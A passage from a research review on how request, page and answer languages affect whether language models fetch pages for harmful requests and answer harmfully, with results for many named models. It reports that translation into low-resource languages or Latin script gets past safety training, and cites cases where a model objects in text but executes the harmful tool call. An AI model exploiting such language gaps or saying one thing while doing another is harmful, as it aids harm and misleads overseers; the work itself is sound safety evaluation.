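A retriever affects an answer only if the model uses it. The admission rate (AR) is the share of requests for which the model calls its search tool. If the AR is higher in Igbo than in English, the model has more chances to give a harmful answer in Igbo, even if the retriever works the same way in both languages.

### Calls and harmful answers

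Multiplying AR by the post-admission harm rate (HR), which counts only requests with a call, gives the share of all requests that end in both a call and a harmful answer, provided that a judge scores every answer after a call:

$$\text{harmful yield} = \text{AR} \times \text{HR}.$$

The results for Qwen-2.5-14B, one of the models that Nawal and colleagues tested in seven languages, show why both the rate of tool calls and the rate of harmful answers after a call matter. In English, the model called the search tool for 40.2% of the harmful requests and gave a harmful answer after 77.3% of those calls. In Haitian Creole, it called the tool for 82.4% of the requests and gave a harmful answer after 69.3% of the calls. Out of every 100 requests, about 31 therefore led to both a call and a harmful answer in English, compared with about 57 in Haitian Creole. The model looks slightly safer in Haitian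 Creole if only the answers after a call are counted.

Across all ten models and seven languages, the judge labelled only 138 of the 6,868 responses made without a tool call as harmful (2.0%). The main exception was Gemma-4-31B in Igbo, at 24.5%. This doesn't show that calling the tool causes the harm, because a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to fetch a page first. However, the English experiments suggest that fetching a page for a harmful request makes a later refusal somewhat less likely.

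### One fixed page for each request

Nawal and colleagues paired each of 296 harmful requests from HarmBench with one English page from HarmURLBench that directly helps with the request. The prompt gives the page's address, so source availability and retriever language bias cannot affect the results.

The researchers used OpenAI models to translate the requests into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Everything else stayed in English, including the tool description and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The system prompt instructed the model to consider whether a request was appropriate and safe before fetching anything, so these admission rates were measured with that instruction in place.

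The ten models fall into three groups. Four are open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and two are open models with 27 and 31 billion. The other four are closed-weight models, which run only on their developers' services: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model received each request once in each language.

Measuring admission doesn't require a judge, because software can detect a tool call by its fixed format. The admission rate in Lao therefore doesn't depend on how well GPT-4o reads Lao. Malformed calls counted as no call. If a model makes more formatting mistakes in a language it handles badly, this rule would lower its admission rate there, which is the opposite of the reported result.

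### More calls outside English

Mean admission was 46.9% in English and 67.4% across the other six languages. The table gives each group's average, weighting all models equally. The last column comes from a second experiment with no address in the prompt.

| Request language | All ten models | Open, 3–14B | Open, 27–31B | Closed-weight | Closed-weight, no address |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 46.9% | 61.7% | 33.1% | 39.1% | 14.9% |
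| Chinese | 53.9% | 68.1% | 45.6% | 44.0% | 27.7% |
| Hindi | 57.9% | 83.1% | 36.5% | 43.4% | 23.9% |
| Swahili | 65.8% | 89.7% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
| Igbo | 74.5% | 92.2% | 41.3% | 73.3% | 57.9% |
| Lao | 75.2% | 92.7% | 39.1% | 75.8% | 37.2% |
| Haitian Creole | 77.1% | 93.7% | 39.3% | 79.5% | 39.5% |

When an address was supplied, the increase in admission over English was statistically significant for every model group in every language. In the four low-resource languages, admission rose by about 30 points for the small open models and 32 for the closed-weight models, but by only 7 for the two larger open models.

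The small increases among closed-weight models in Chinese and Hindi come almost entirely from GPT-4.1, whose search rate rose from 46.3% in English to about 64% in both languages. The other three closed-weight models averaged 36.7% in English, 37.2% in Chinese and 36.2% in Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 called the search tool 5.1 percentage points less often in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

Gemini 2.5 Flash called the tool for 40% to 48% of the requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, but for 100% in Lao and Haitian Creole. This odd jump may reflect a difference in how those two runs were set up. The overall pattern doesn't depend on Gemini, though, because the other three closed-weight models averaged 68% in Lao and 73% in Haitian Creole, compared with 39% in English.

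The effect of language also depends on the type of request. Eighty of the 296 requests ask for copyrighted text, and the ten models fetched the page for 88.2% of these in English, which left little room for an increase. The fetch rate rose most for harassment requests, from 8.2% in English to an average of 59.4% in the four low-resource languages. For requests about chemical and biological harm, it rose from 27.9% to 53.3%. Excluding the copyright requests, the closed-weight models fetched the page for 24.9% of requests in English, 26.6% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.2% in the low-resource languages.

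### Requests without a web address

When a user supplies a web address, the model may open the page only because it was told to. To test this, Nawal and colleagues gave the four closed-weight models the same requests with a general instruction to consult the web instead of an address, so the models had to write the address of any page they opened.

Admission was 14.9% in English and between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other languages. All four models called the tool more often in every other language than in English, including Claude Sonnet 4 in Chinese and Hindi.

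Some of the additional calls may have been harmless, such as those to look up a page about preventing the crime. GPT-4.1 therefore sorted all 4,047 calls by the address the model had written. In English, 96.7% of the calls were for material for the harmful task, compared with 73.2% to 93.2% in the other languages. Counting only requests with at least one such call reduces the Igbo rate from 57.9% to 46.0%, but most of the gap remains because the English rate is then 14.8%.

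Nearly all the English calls were for copyrighted text. When the researchers removed the copyright requests, the English call rate fell to 1.6%, or three or four of the remaining 216 requests per model. In 24 comparisons between a model's rate of calls seeking harmful material in English and its rate in another language, the English rate was still lower in 23 and tied in one.

Other models may behave differently even in English. In earlier work on English requests, Nawal and colleagues found that ten of eleven models fetched pages they chose themselves for at least 5% of harmful requests, and six did so for at least 26.7%. Neither experiment included a search engine, so both show only whether a model tries to retrieve something, not what a search would have returned.

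### A general readiness to call tools

A model might call tools more often for any request in Igbo, perhaps because it has less Igbo training to draw on and relies more on outside text. The increase would then have little to do with safety. To check this, Nawal and colleagues replaced each harmful request with a harmless request to summarise the same page. They ran eight of the ten models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, leaving out the two larger open models.

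In the closed-weight models, admission for harmless requests was nearly the same in English (95.5%) and Igbo (95.3%), but admission for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The difference between the two rates, which measures how well a model separates harmless from harmful requests at this stage, fell from 56.5 points to 22.0. It fell to 41.0 points in Swahili, and only slightly in Chinese (52.1) and Hindi (51.3).

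The harmless rate was already close to 100%, but it should still have risen a little if Igbo had made calls more likely in general. The increase in harmful admission implies that the odds of a call rose by a factor of about 4.3. The same increase in odds would have raised harmless admission from 95.5% to about 98.9%. Harmless admission didn't rise at all, so a general readiness to call tools is a poor explanation for the increase in harmful admission in these models.

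The small open models almost stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In Igbo, they called the tool for 93.7% of the harmless requests and 92.2% of the harmful ones. They could rarely say what an Igbo request was asking for, so they probably fetched the page without recognising the harm. The closed-weight models usually understood the requests, so failure to understand can explain only part of their increase.

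### Translation errors

A bad translation can make a harmful request sound harmless, and a model would then be right to fetch the page. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, compared the Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili translations with the English originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked all four low-resource languages under a stricter rule, accepting a translation only if it fully preserved the meaning and the harmful intent. It accepted 74.0% of the Igbo translations, 88.5% of the Lao, 91.2% of the Swahili and 96.6% of the Haitian Creole.

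Nawal and colleagues then kept only the requests that all three judges had accepted. This left 202 of the 296 Igbo requests, and the ten-model increase over English fell from 27.5 points to 23.3 (95% interval 20.2 to 26.3). In Swahili, 263 requests remained and the increase stayed at 18.9 points. Errors that these judges can detect therefore account for a small part of the increase in Igbo and none of it in Swahili.

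Automated judges may fail to flag a sentence that preserves the meaning but that no Igbo speaker would write. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers to check the translated requests. Until native speakers do, the results apply to machine-translated Igbo, which may be harder for a model to interpret than a real user's request.

The choice of translator also made a difference. The researchers retranslated the Hindi and Igbo requests with another OpenAI model and repeated the test on the closed-weight models. The increase over English fell from 34.2 points to 29.7 in Igbo and from 4.3 to 1.0 in Hindi. Most of the Igbo increase remained, but the Hindi increase, already small, may be mostly due to the wording of the first translation.

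### Translating requests back into English

In another test, Nawal and colleagues translated the requests back into English before giving them to the closed-weight models. If the language itself causes the increase, admission should return to the English level of 39.1%.

| Original translation | Admission in that language | Admission after translation back into English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
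| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |

Translating the requests back into English removes about two-thirds of the gap in Igbo and more than three-quarters in Swahili, though Nawal and colleagues emphasise that the gap doesn't disappear. The models then read English in every case, so the remaining 10.9 points in Igbo must come from changes in wording over the two translations, not from the language of the request. The second translation introduces errors of its own, so the wording of the Igbo requests probably accounts for less than those 10.9 points, though likely for more than the automated judges detected.

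When the Chinese requests are translated back into English, the increase is at least as large as it was in Chinese. This result, the Hindi retranslation and the outsized influence of GPT-4.1 make it doubtful that Chinese or Hindi itself raises admission much in closed-weight models when the user supplies an address. The increases without an address were larger, at 12.8 and 9.0 points, but those requests were also translations, and the back-translation test didn't cover that setting. The evidence that the language itself raises admission is much stronger for the low-resource languages.

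### Script and the language of the instructions

Script can't explain the whole pattern. Lao, Hindi and Chinese use scripts that are much rarer than the Latin alphabet in most models' training data, but Igbo, Swahili and Haitian Creole use the Latin alphabet and also show large increases. Nawal and colleagues also rewrote the Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters. Admission for closed-weight models rose from 43.4% to 69.7% in Hindi and from 43.9% to 74.4% in Chinese, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23.6% to 81.0%. Admission should have fallen if the original scripts had caused the extra calls.

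These two languages are plentiful on the web, but few people write long requests in them using Latin letters. When the requests were written that way, their admission rates came close to the Igbo rate, possibly because safety training is less effective on text that looks unlike the training examples, whatever the language. Chinese is also more ambiguous in Latin letters than in characters, so the models may have understood some requests less well.

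The main experiment paired non-English requests with English instructions, a mismatch that could have confused the models. The researchers therefore translated the system prompt and the tool's description into the language of the request. Closed-weight admission rose by 5.8 points in Chinese, 11.2 in both Hindi and Swahili, and 12.1 in Igbo. An English interface apparently makes the gap look smaller than it would be in a fully translated product. The models may also be worse at following the instruction to consider safety when it isn't in English, but the test can't confirm this because the researchers translated the prompt and the tool description together.

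The sizes of these increases are less certain than their direction. With the English interface, the admission rate in this test was 26.7% in Hindi and 52.7% in Igbo, well below the 43.4% and 73.3% in the main experiment. The test may have covered only some of the requests.

Changing the instructions can also change admission within one language. For the four small open models, Nawal and colleagues added a safety warning to the system prompt and a line ruling out harmful uses to the tool description. Together, these changes lowered mean admission from 67.7% to 55.8%, but the warning alone raised admission for Qwen-2.5-3B from 67.2% to 82.4%. Scores for two languages are therefore hard to compare unless both tests used the same instructions.

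The wording of the web address had less influence. Across 14 forms of address, including government-style domains, shortened links and addresses that named the harmful subject, the small open models' admission rate for harmful requests stayed between 60.9% and 68.5%.

### Harmful tool use in another benchmark

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent comparison. It tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as excluding women from a list of job applicants, in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The models had 21 ordinary office tools and no retrieval system. A judge read each model's tool calls and text and decided whether it had carried out the harmful action. This measure is stricter than admission, which counts any call.

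Each request came with either an ethical system prompt, which told the model to refuse harmful requests, or a neutral one, which left this instruction out. With the ethical prompt, the harmful-action rate was higher in Hindi than in English for 14 models, lower for 4 and tied for 12. The rate was also significantly higher in Portuguese than in English, but not in Spanish or Chinese. With the neutral prompt, the rate was higher in Hindi and Spanish than in English. The Hindi result was no longer significant when Bonás and colleagues used only the 102 scenarios with complete data.

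With the ethical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 1.23% of the harmful requests in English and 40.22% in Hindi, an extreme gap. The choice of prompt usually mattered more than the language. Across all models and languages, the harmful-action rate was 2.76% with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one.

These results are consistent with Nawal and colleagues' finding that language can affect a harmful request before the model writes its final answer, and they suggest that the effect is uneven among widely used languages. They don't replicate the largest admission gaps, since *Lumen-bench* includes no low-resource language. The two studies also share a weakness. Bonás and colleagues wrote their scenarios in Portuguese and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate them, with no systematic review by bilingual speakers. Their comparison of Portuguese with English is therefore also a comparison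 of original wording with machine translation.

Bonás and colleagues also found that in 8.57% of the cases with a substantive call, the model refused or objected in its text but made a call that carried out the harmful request. An evaluator who searched only the text for refusals would miss these cases. The exact share is uncertain because a human reviewer confirmed only two-thirds of the judge's labels for this category in a small Portuguese sample.

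An earlier benchmark, *MAPS* (2025), tests agent performance and security in 12 languages. It keeps the agent, tools and prompts fixed and changes only the language of the input. Its "Multilingual Effect" is the English score minus the average score in the other 11 languages, with the sign reversed for security so that a higher value always means a worse result outside English. This average can hide a large problem in one language. Averaging Claude Haiku 4.5's results over Chinese, Hindi and Igbo would hide one in the same way.

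### Newer models and harmless tasks

Newer models have replaced all four closed-weight models in the admission study. Results from one additional model, o4-mini, suggest that a low admission rate in English doesn't guarantee a low rate in other languages. It called the tool for 5 of the 296 harmful requests in English (1.7%), but for 16.9% in Igbo and 18.9% in Lao. It is unclear whether current models have a similar gap.

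*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Terra, on the same harmless tasks in 23 languages. On a benchmark of service tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, the models made between 0.93 and 1.13 times as many tool calls in low-resource languages as in English. They evidently don't call tools more often for every kind of request in those languages, which fits the results for harmless requests in the older models.

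In shopping tasks, by contrast, the models made 1.31 to 1.80 times as many calls in low-resource languages, and for most models, repeated product searches accounted for at least half of the increase. The models had to search a translated catalogue that ranked products by the words they shared with the query. In low-resource languages, 53.7% to 68.7% of the searches returned nothing, compared with 6.1% to 17.1% in English. In one Telugu task, Qwen-3.8-Max began with English search phrases and made 158 product searches before finishing, compared with five when the task was in English.

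These repeated searches would distort a safety test that counted every call. A model could seem much more willing to search for harmful material in Telugu when it was only retrying a failed query. Nawal and colleagues avoid this by counting each request once, however many calls the model makes. In a live system, evaluators would need to record the number of requests that led to at least one call separately from the total number of calls.

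Smaller models can have trouble deciding whether to search. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025), which uses Bulgarian as its test case, reports that even strong multilingual models struggle to tell when a request in a language other than English requires a tool. Extra training on 10,035 bilingual examples improved tool-call accuracy by up to 28.75%. A model with this weakness might call a tool too often or too rarely, whether or not the request is harmful.

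A model can correctly decide to search and still write a bad query. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes "argument language mismatch", in which a model chooses the right tool but fills in its inputs in the wrong language. An admission rate would count a Swahili query to an English-only catalogue as a call, even if the query returned nothing.

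## How document and answer languages change harm

The language of a retrieved page and the language of the model's answer can each affect how harmful the answer is. In ordinary use the two tend to change together, since a Chinese request is more likely to bring up Chinese pages and usually gets a Chinese answer. Nawal and colleagues changed them one at a time, keeping every request in English.

### Translating only the page

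The researchers first translated each stored page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili and changed nothing else. They used an OpenAI model, which they instructed not to summarise, refuse or add warnings. Two automated judges each accepted at least 97% of the translations in every language.

Translated pages did not make the answers consistently more harmful. The average harm rate after a fetch fell by 0.9 points in the four small open models and by 3.1 points in the four closed-weight models. The two larger open models had different limits on page length in their English and translated runs, so their results can't isolate the effect of language.

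| Page language | Harm rate, open 3–14B | Harm rate, closed-weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 64.3% | 46.5% |
| Chinese | 60.3% | 43.2% |
| Hindi | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| Igbo | 61.7% | 39.7% |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 42.9% |

In comparisons of the same requests across page languages, only the closed-weight models' drop in harm rate with Igbo pages was statistically significant (p = 0.005, before correction for multiple tests). These models may process Igbo less well and so extract less information from Igbo pages. Individual models' harm rates also rose or fell a lot depending on the page language. Llama-3.2-3B's harm rate was 40.0% with English pages, 21.9% with Chinese pages and 52.3% with Swahili pages, but the English figure is based on only 80 scored answers.

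The result for the small open models depends on how the average is calculated. Weighting the four models equally gives the fall of 0.9 points, while pooling all their answers gives a rise from 68.9% to 74.0%. Pooling gives more weight to models with more scored answers, and the number of scored answers fell from 473 with English pages to about 390 per translated language. On matched requests, these models showed no significant change in any of the four languages. The pooled rise therefore probably reflects a change in which answers were scored more than a change in the answers themselves.

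Translating the page mostly tests reading in another language, because 83% to 98% of the answers, depending on the model group, were still in English. Translating the request changes the language of the answer much more. Closed-weight models answered in English for only 6% of Chinese and Hindi requests and 22% of Igbo and Swahili requests.

The small open models often answered in English even when the request was in another language, doing so for 69% of Swahili requests and 89% of Lao requests. Their harm rate for Lao requests therefore mostly measures harm in English answers.

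### Requiring an answer in the page's language

In the second experiment, the request was still in English and the page was still translated. One version of the system prompt told the model to respond only in English, and the other told it to respond only in the page's language. The closed-weight models nearly always followed the language instruction. They answered in English 99.2% of the time when told to use English, and in another language 97.4% of the time when told to use the page's language.

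Nawal and colleagues then compared pairs of answers from the same model to the same request with the same translated page, one answer in English and the other in the page's language. They counted a pair only if the model fetched the page and the judge returned a usable label both times. Across the 1,448 pairs from closed-weight models, the harm rate was 50.3% for answers in English and 57.4% for answers in the page's language.

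| Models | Page language | Pairs | Harm, English answer | Harm, page-language answer | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed-weight | Chinese, Hindi | 757 | 51.9% | 64.2% | +12.3 (9.2 to 15.5) |
| Closed-weight | Igbo, Swahili | 691 | 48.5% | 49.9% | +1.4 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Open 27–31B | Chinese, Hindi | 320 | 53.8% | 66.3% | +12.5 (7.1 to 17.9) |
| Open 27–31B | Igbo, Swahili | 260 | 60.0% | 59.2% | −0.8 (−4.7 to 3.1) |
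| Open 3–14B | Chinese, Hindi | 548 | 81.4% | 79.6% | −1.8 (−5.2 to 1.6) |
| Open 3–14B | Igbo, Swahili | 543 | 78.6% | 65.4% | −13.3 (−18.0 to −8.4) |

The average change of +1.4 points for closed-weight models in Igbo and Swahili hides differences between the models. GPT-4.1's harm rate fell by 21.7 points when it had to answer in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three models. Without GPT-4.1, the average change in Igbo and Swahili is +9.2 points. GPT-4.1 shouldn't be excluded just because it differs from the rest, but the +1.4 average doesn't show that answering in these languages makes no difference to closed-weight models. The overall increase stays between 5.9 and 9.6 points whichever of the four models the researchers leave out.

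Two of the other results also depend largely on one model each. Qwen-3.5-27B's 35.6-point rise in Chinese accounts for 70% of the larger open models' increase in Chinese and Hindi. Most of the small open models' fall in Igbo and Swahili comes from Qwen-2.5-3B. Without that model, the change is +1.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

Errors by the judge explain little of the increase in harmful answers from closed-weight models. GPT-5.5 rescored the same pairs and found a rise from 48.7% to 54.1%. GPT-4o scored 57.4% of the page-language answers as harmful in their original languages and 56.3% after they were translated into English.

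### Why the answers became more harmful

An automated judge also sorted the closed-weight models' harmless answers by type. Refusals fell from 35.6% to 27.8% of the paired answers in Chinese and from 36.6% to 26.6% in Hindi, but rose by 7.3 percentage points in Igbo and 17.6 in Swahili. The models therefore seem to have become more willing to help when they wrote in Chinese or Hindi, but not in Swahili.

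Across all four languages, 183 pairs had a harmless answer in English and a harmful one in the page's language, and 80 had the reverse, a net increase of 103 harmful answers. Lost refusals account for 36 of that increase. Another 36 come from requests that the model declined because of trouble with the page's language when it was told to answer in English. It stopped raising that difficulty when told to answer in the page's language.

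The English instruction made the answer's language differ from the page's, while the other instruction made them match. The experiment can't separate the effect of writing in Chinese from the effect of matching the page, because it had no condition with an English page and a Chinese answer.

Answer language also explains only part of the rise in harm when someone asks in another language. With translated requests and English pages, the closed-weight models' harm rate rose by 22.2 points in Chinese, 19.4 in Hindi, 39.1 in Igbo and 29.0 in Swahili, counting only requests for which the model fetched the page both when asked in English and when asked in the other language. Changing the answer language alone raised it by 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi and by 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili. Answer language could therefore account for roughly half of the rise in Chinese and Hindi and very little of it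 in Igbo and Swahili. This estimate could be well off, because the two experiments used pages in different languages and the effects may not add up.

### An instruction that comes before the tool call

The model received the answer-language instruction before it decided whether to fetch the page, so the instruction could change which requests got an answer as well as the answers themselves.

Across the four page languages, the closed-weight models had 1,914 scored answers under the English instruction and 1,602 under the page-language instruction. For Claude Sonnet 4 with Igbo pages, the number fell from 149 to 74. Some of the missing answers may come from calls that returned no text, which Nawal and colleagues left out of the harm rates, but fewer calls probably explain part of the drop.

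Across all scored answers, the harm rate is 43.5% under the English instruction and 57.4% under the page-language instruction. This 13.9-point increase is almost twice the 7.1 points found in matched pairs because 466 answers under the English instruction have no scored partner under the page-language instruction. The published rates imply that only about 22% of those 466 were harmful, compared with 50% of the paired answers under the English instruction. Their absence from the page-language results raises the harm rate without any individual answer becoming more harmful.

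Matching removes this distortion, but the pairs include only requests that the model acted on under both instructions. These may be the requests it was most willing to help with, so the 7.1-point figure might not hold for the requests that matching excluded.

Harmful yield, the share of all cases that end in an answer scored as harmful, avoids both problems because it counts every request. Four models, 296 requests and four page languages make 4,736 cases under each instruction. If every unscored case counts as harmless, the yield is roughly 17.6% under the English instruction and 19.4% under the page-language instruction, an increase of about two points. An experiment that gave the instruction only after the fetch would isolate the instruction's effect on the answer.

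### Choosing among documents in different languages

These experiments gave the model a single page. A real search returns several, often in more than one language, and the model may rely more on pages in some languages than in others. Researchers call this a language preference of the generator (the language model that writes the answer). The retriever may also have its own language bias.

In an early test, *Not All Languages are Equal*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave six models eight documents at once, each in a different language and each with a different invented answer to the same question, so no answer was more correct than another. English answers were the most common overall, followed for most models by those in other European languages. The models also favoured the language of the question. When asked in Portuguese, GPT-4o scored 48.1 for the Portuguese answer and 35.8 for the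 English one.

It took three non-English documents that agreed with each other to match the influence of one English document on Qwen2-7B, and four on GPT-3.5. The English document had the most influence when it came first.

In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) studied conflicts between two documents. They invented a festival and a war and wrote two versions of each, with different facts or the views of opposite sides. They translated the documents into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, and asked each model 43 questions in every combination of question and document languages (5,375 prompts per model). To find which document an answer came from, they translated the answer into English and compared it with reference answers based on each version.

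On average, 42% of the answers came from a document in the language of the question and 30% from a document in another language. Another 9% drew on both, and 20% matched neither. The preference for the question's language was strongest for broad requests, such as one for everything about the festival (57% to 25%). It nearly disappeared for questions about a fact that only one document contained (41% to 40%). The models could evidently use a document in another language when only that document contained the fact, but a user would have to know to ask about it.

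When no document was in the question's language, the models tended to favour documents in higher-resource languages. They drew 49% of answers from English documents and 40% from Arabic ones, with German, Chinese and Hindi in between.

### Preference or reading ability

A model may cite an English page more often than a Swahili one because it favours English or because it can't read Swahili well. Tests with conflicting documents don't separate these explanations. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap more precisely in a more tightly controlled experiment, but doesn't separate them either.

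The researchers started with everyday questions from Reddit, each with several relevant English web pages. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, citing a numbered page for every statement. After automated checks, the researchers kept 792 statements whose citation was clearly right. They then showed six open models each statement with its question and pages, and recorded whether each model's most likely next token was the number of the correct page. In each comparison, they machine-translated only the correct page, keeping its content and position the same.

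| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 41.3% | 30.4% |
| Aya-23-8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

Every model cited the correct page less often when that page was in another language. The average drop was 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The drop was larger when the page appeared in the middle of the context than at the beginning or end.

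The drops that Ki and colleagues describe as a preference for English could also come from poor reading of the other languages. To cite the right page, a model has to recognise that the page supports the statement, which is harder if it reads the language poorly. Swahili and Bengali show the largest drops, which is what poor reading would produce. The o3 reports also drew on the English pages, so a statement may share wording with the English page but not with its translation. Ki and colleagues report that similarity of meaning between the question and the page can't fully explain the gap, and that the gap remains with a different translation system, but neither check rules out poor reading.

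Their second test also used translated questions and reports. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct page was in the question's language and the other pages were in English. Reading ability alone does not easily explain this, since an English page should be at least as easy to read as a Korean or Arabic one. Having the correct page in the question's language evidently helps, perhaps because that page also stands out from the rest.

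A third test paired one relevant page with one irrelevant page for 231 questions in English. Compared with having both pages in English, accuracy was lower when only the relevant page was in another language and higher when only the irrelevant page was. Irrelevant text therefore distracted the model from the relevant page more when it was in English.

*On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives a more favourable picture of models' reading ability. The study tested four models on three question-answering datasets covering 48 languages, varying the language of the relevant passage and adding distracting passages in several languages. The models were surprisingly good at finding the relevant information in a foreign-language passage, but much worse at writing a full answer in the right language. Distracting passages lowered answer quality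 whatever their language, and slightly more when they were in the language of the question. This is consistent with the result for irrelevant English pages and English questions.

Wu and colleagues also found that models often found the correct answer in a foreign-language document but left it in the document's language. They scored answers in two ways, first accepting a correct answer in any language and then accepting only one in the language of the question. Under the stricter scoring, Qwen2-7B's average across documents in four languages fell from 52.4 to 24.7, and GPT-3.5's fell from 48.5 to 14.9. In a safety test, a judge that expects an answer in the user's language could mistake a reply in the document's language for a failure to help, even though the user could easily translate it.

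### Harmless questions and harmful requests

All four of these preference studies used harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues chose fictional topics partly because real controversies might trigger safety measures in English and other high-resource languages and affect their results. Safety tests are meant to assess those same safety measures. It is therefore still an open question whether a model's preference among documents changes its answers to harmful requests.

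The results extend most easily to misinformation, because repeating a false claim is much like answering an ordinary question. Suppose a question retrieves a Hindi page with a false claim and an English page with the correct account, whether it is asked in Hindi or English. If the average shares in *Faux Polyglot* applied, about 42% of the answers would rely on the false page when the question was in Hindi, compared with 30% when it was in English. The shares may differ for real topics, since a model may have learned in training which account is true.

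The effect of language is harder to predict for dangerous requests. If a user asks in Swahili and the model retrieves English instructions and a Swahili warning against the act, a model that favours the request's language would rely more on the warning, while one that favours English would rely more on the instructions. But relying on the warning doesn't guarantee a safe answer, because pages that opposed the request still raised harm scores for several models in the English experiments. A model might also refuse because of the request itself, whichever page it favours.

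Ki and colleagues mainly measured which page a model cites for a statement that o3 had already written, so their results may not show which page shapes a harmful answer. A model could take dangerous details from an English page and cite a Swahili one, or cite nothing. A direct test would put a page that helps with a harmful request and a page that opposes it in the same context, swap their languages, and compare the harm rates.

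## When a harmless answer is not a refusal

Suppose a model has retrieved instructions for a crime and has to answer in Igbo. It might give a safety refusal or an information refusal. It might also decline because it has trouble with Igbo (a language deflection), or attempt an answer that is too vague, mistaken or garbled to use (a realisation failure). A harm judge labels all four responses "not harmful", but only the safety refusal shows that the model declined because the request was harmful.

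The five-point scale that Nawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o has no score for failed answers. A score of one means the model declined or steered the user towards something safe, and two means it gave a restrained answer that doesn't endorse the request. Garbled Igbo contains no usable help, so it will usually score one or two, just as a refusal would.

Counting every harmless answer as safe makes a model look safer in languages it understands poorly. Suppose a model helps with 60% of the harmful requests it understands and none of those it misunderstands. If it understands every request in English but only half of them in Igbo, its harm rate will be 60% in English and 30% in Igbo. It would look twice as safe in Igbo even though it is equally willing to help in both languages.

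Harmful answers and failures to follow instructions can also rise together. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, cite a test of GPT-4 in 19 languages by Shen and colleagues. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, while the rate at which GPT-4 followed instructions fell from nearly 100% to about 80%. If GPT-4 had followed instructions equally well in every language, its harm rate in the low-resource ones would probably have been higher.

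### Testing whether models understand the request

Nawal and colleagues gave each of their ten models the translated request without a tool or web address. They told the model to summarise the request in one English sentence and label it harmful or safe, without fulfilling or refusing it. GPT-4o compared the summary with the original English request. A summary passed if it identified the same task, target and topic, even in softer wording. Because the summary is in English, a model that reads Swahili well but writes it badly can still pass.

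The table shows the share of summaries that passed.

| Request language | Open, 3–14B | Open, 27–31B | Closed-weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | 93.6% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Hindi | 82.3% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | 83.4% | 91.8% |
| Swahili | 44.0% | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| Lao | 27.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Igbo | 10.0% | 60.1% | 73.5% |

The small open models understood almost every English request but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the requests in the four low-resource languages. The true rates are probably a little lower, because the researchers left out the 4% to 10% of outputs that had no usable summary. Poor translations explain little of the Igbo result, since the rate rose only from 10.0% to 14.2% when the researchers limited the test to translations that passed the strictest checks.

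The averages hide large differences between models. In Swahili, Llama-3.1-8B understood 75.9% of the requests and Qwen-2.5-3B understood 8.1%. Swahili was also the exception for Llama in the hidden-state measurements by Oppong and colleagues.

When the small models understood a request in a low-resource language, they labelled it harmful about as often as in English (58% to 72%, depending on the language, compared with 67%). Their main difficulty was therefore understanding the request, not recognising that it was harmful.

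Nawal and colleagues then compared these results with the harm labels for the same requests. On requests that the small models had understood, the harm rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the low-resource languages. On requests they had not understood, it was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in the low-resource languages. We would expect this pattern if misunderstanding caused the lower harm rate.

However, these figures leave out copyright requests, for which an answer is harmful if it reproduces the page's text. With those requests included, the harm rate also fell on requests the models had understood, from 79.8% to 69.4%. Misunderstanding therefore explains less of the fall across the full set of requests.

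The harm rate was still 53.7% on requests the models had failed to summarise, which is also surprising. Every page in this experiment directly helps with the harmful request, so a model can give harmful help just by summarising the page. The page may also have helped the model work out what the user wanted. In a live search, where many pages are less useful, misunderstanding the request would probably reduce the harm rate more.

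### What the harmless answers contained

To see why answers were labelled harmless, Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort them by type. It received the English request, the page, the answer and the original harm score. The four categories were refusals, language deflections, realisation failures, and "harm-like" answers, which GPT-5.4-mini classified as at least partly harmful despite their original label.

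The table covers the experiment in which the request was in English and the model had to answer in the language of the translated page.

| Models | Answer language | Refusal | Language deflection | Realisation failure | Harm-like |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open, 3–14B | Chinese | 50.5% | 8.4% | 28.4% | 12.6% |
| Open, 3–14B | Hindi | 30.5% | 25.7% | 39.0% | 4.8% |
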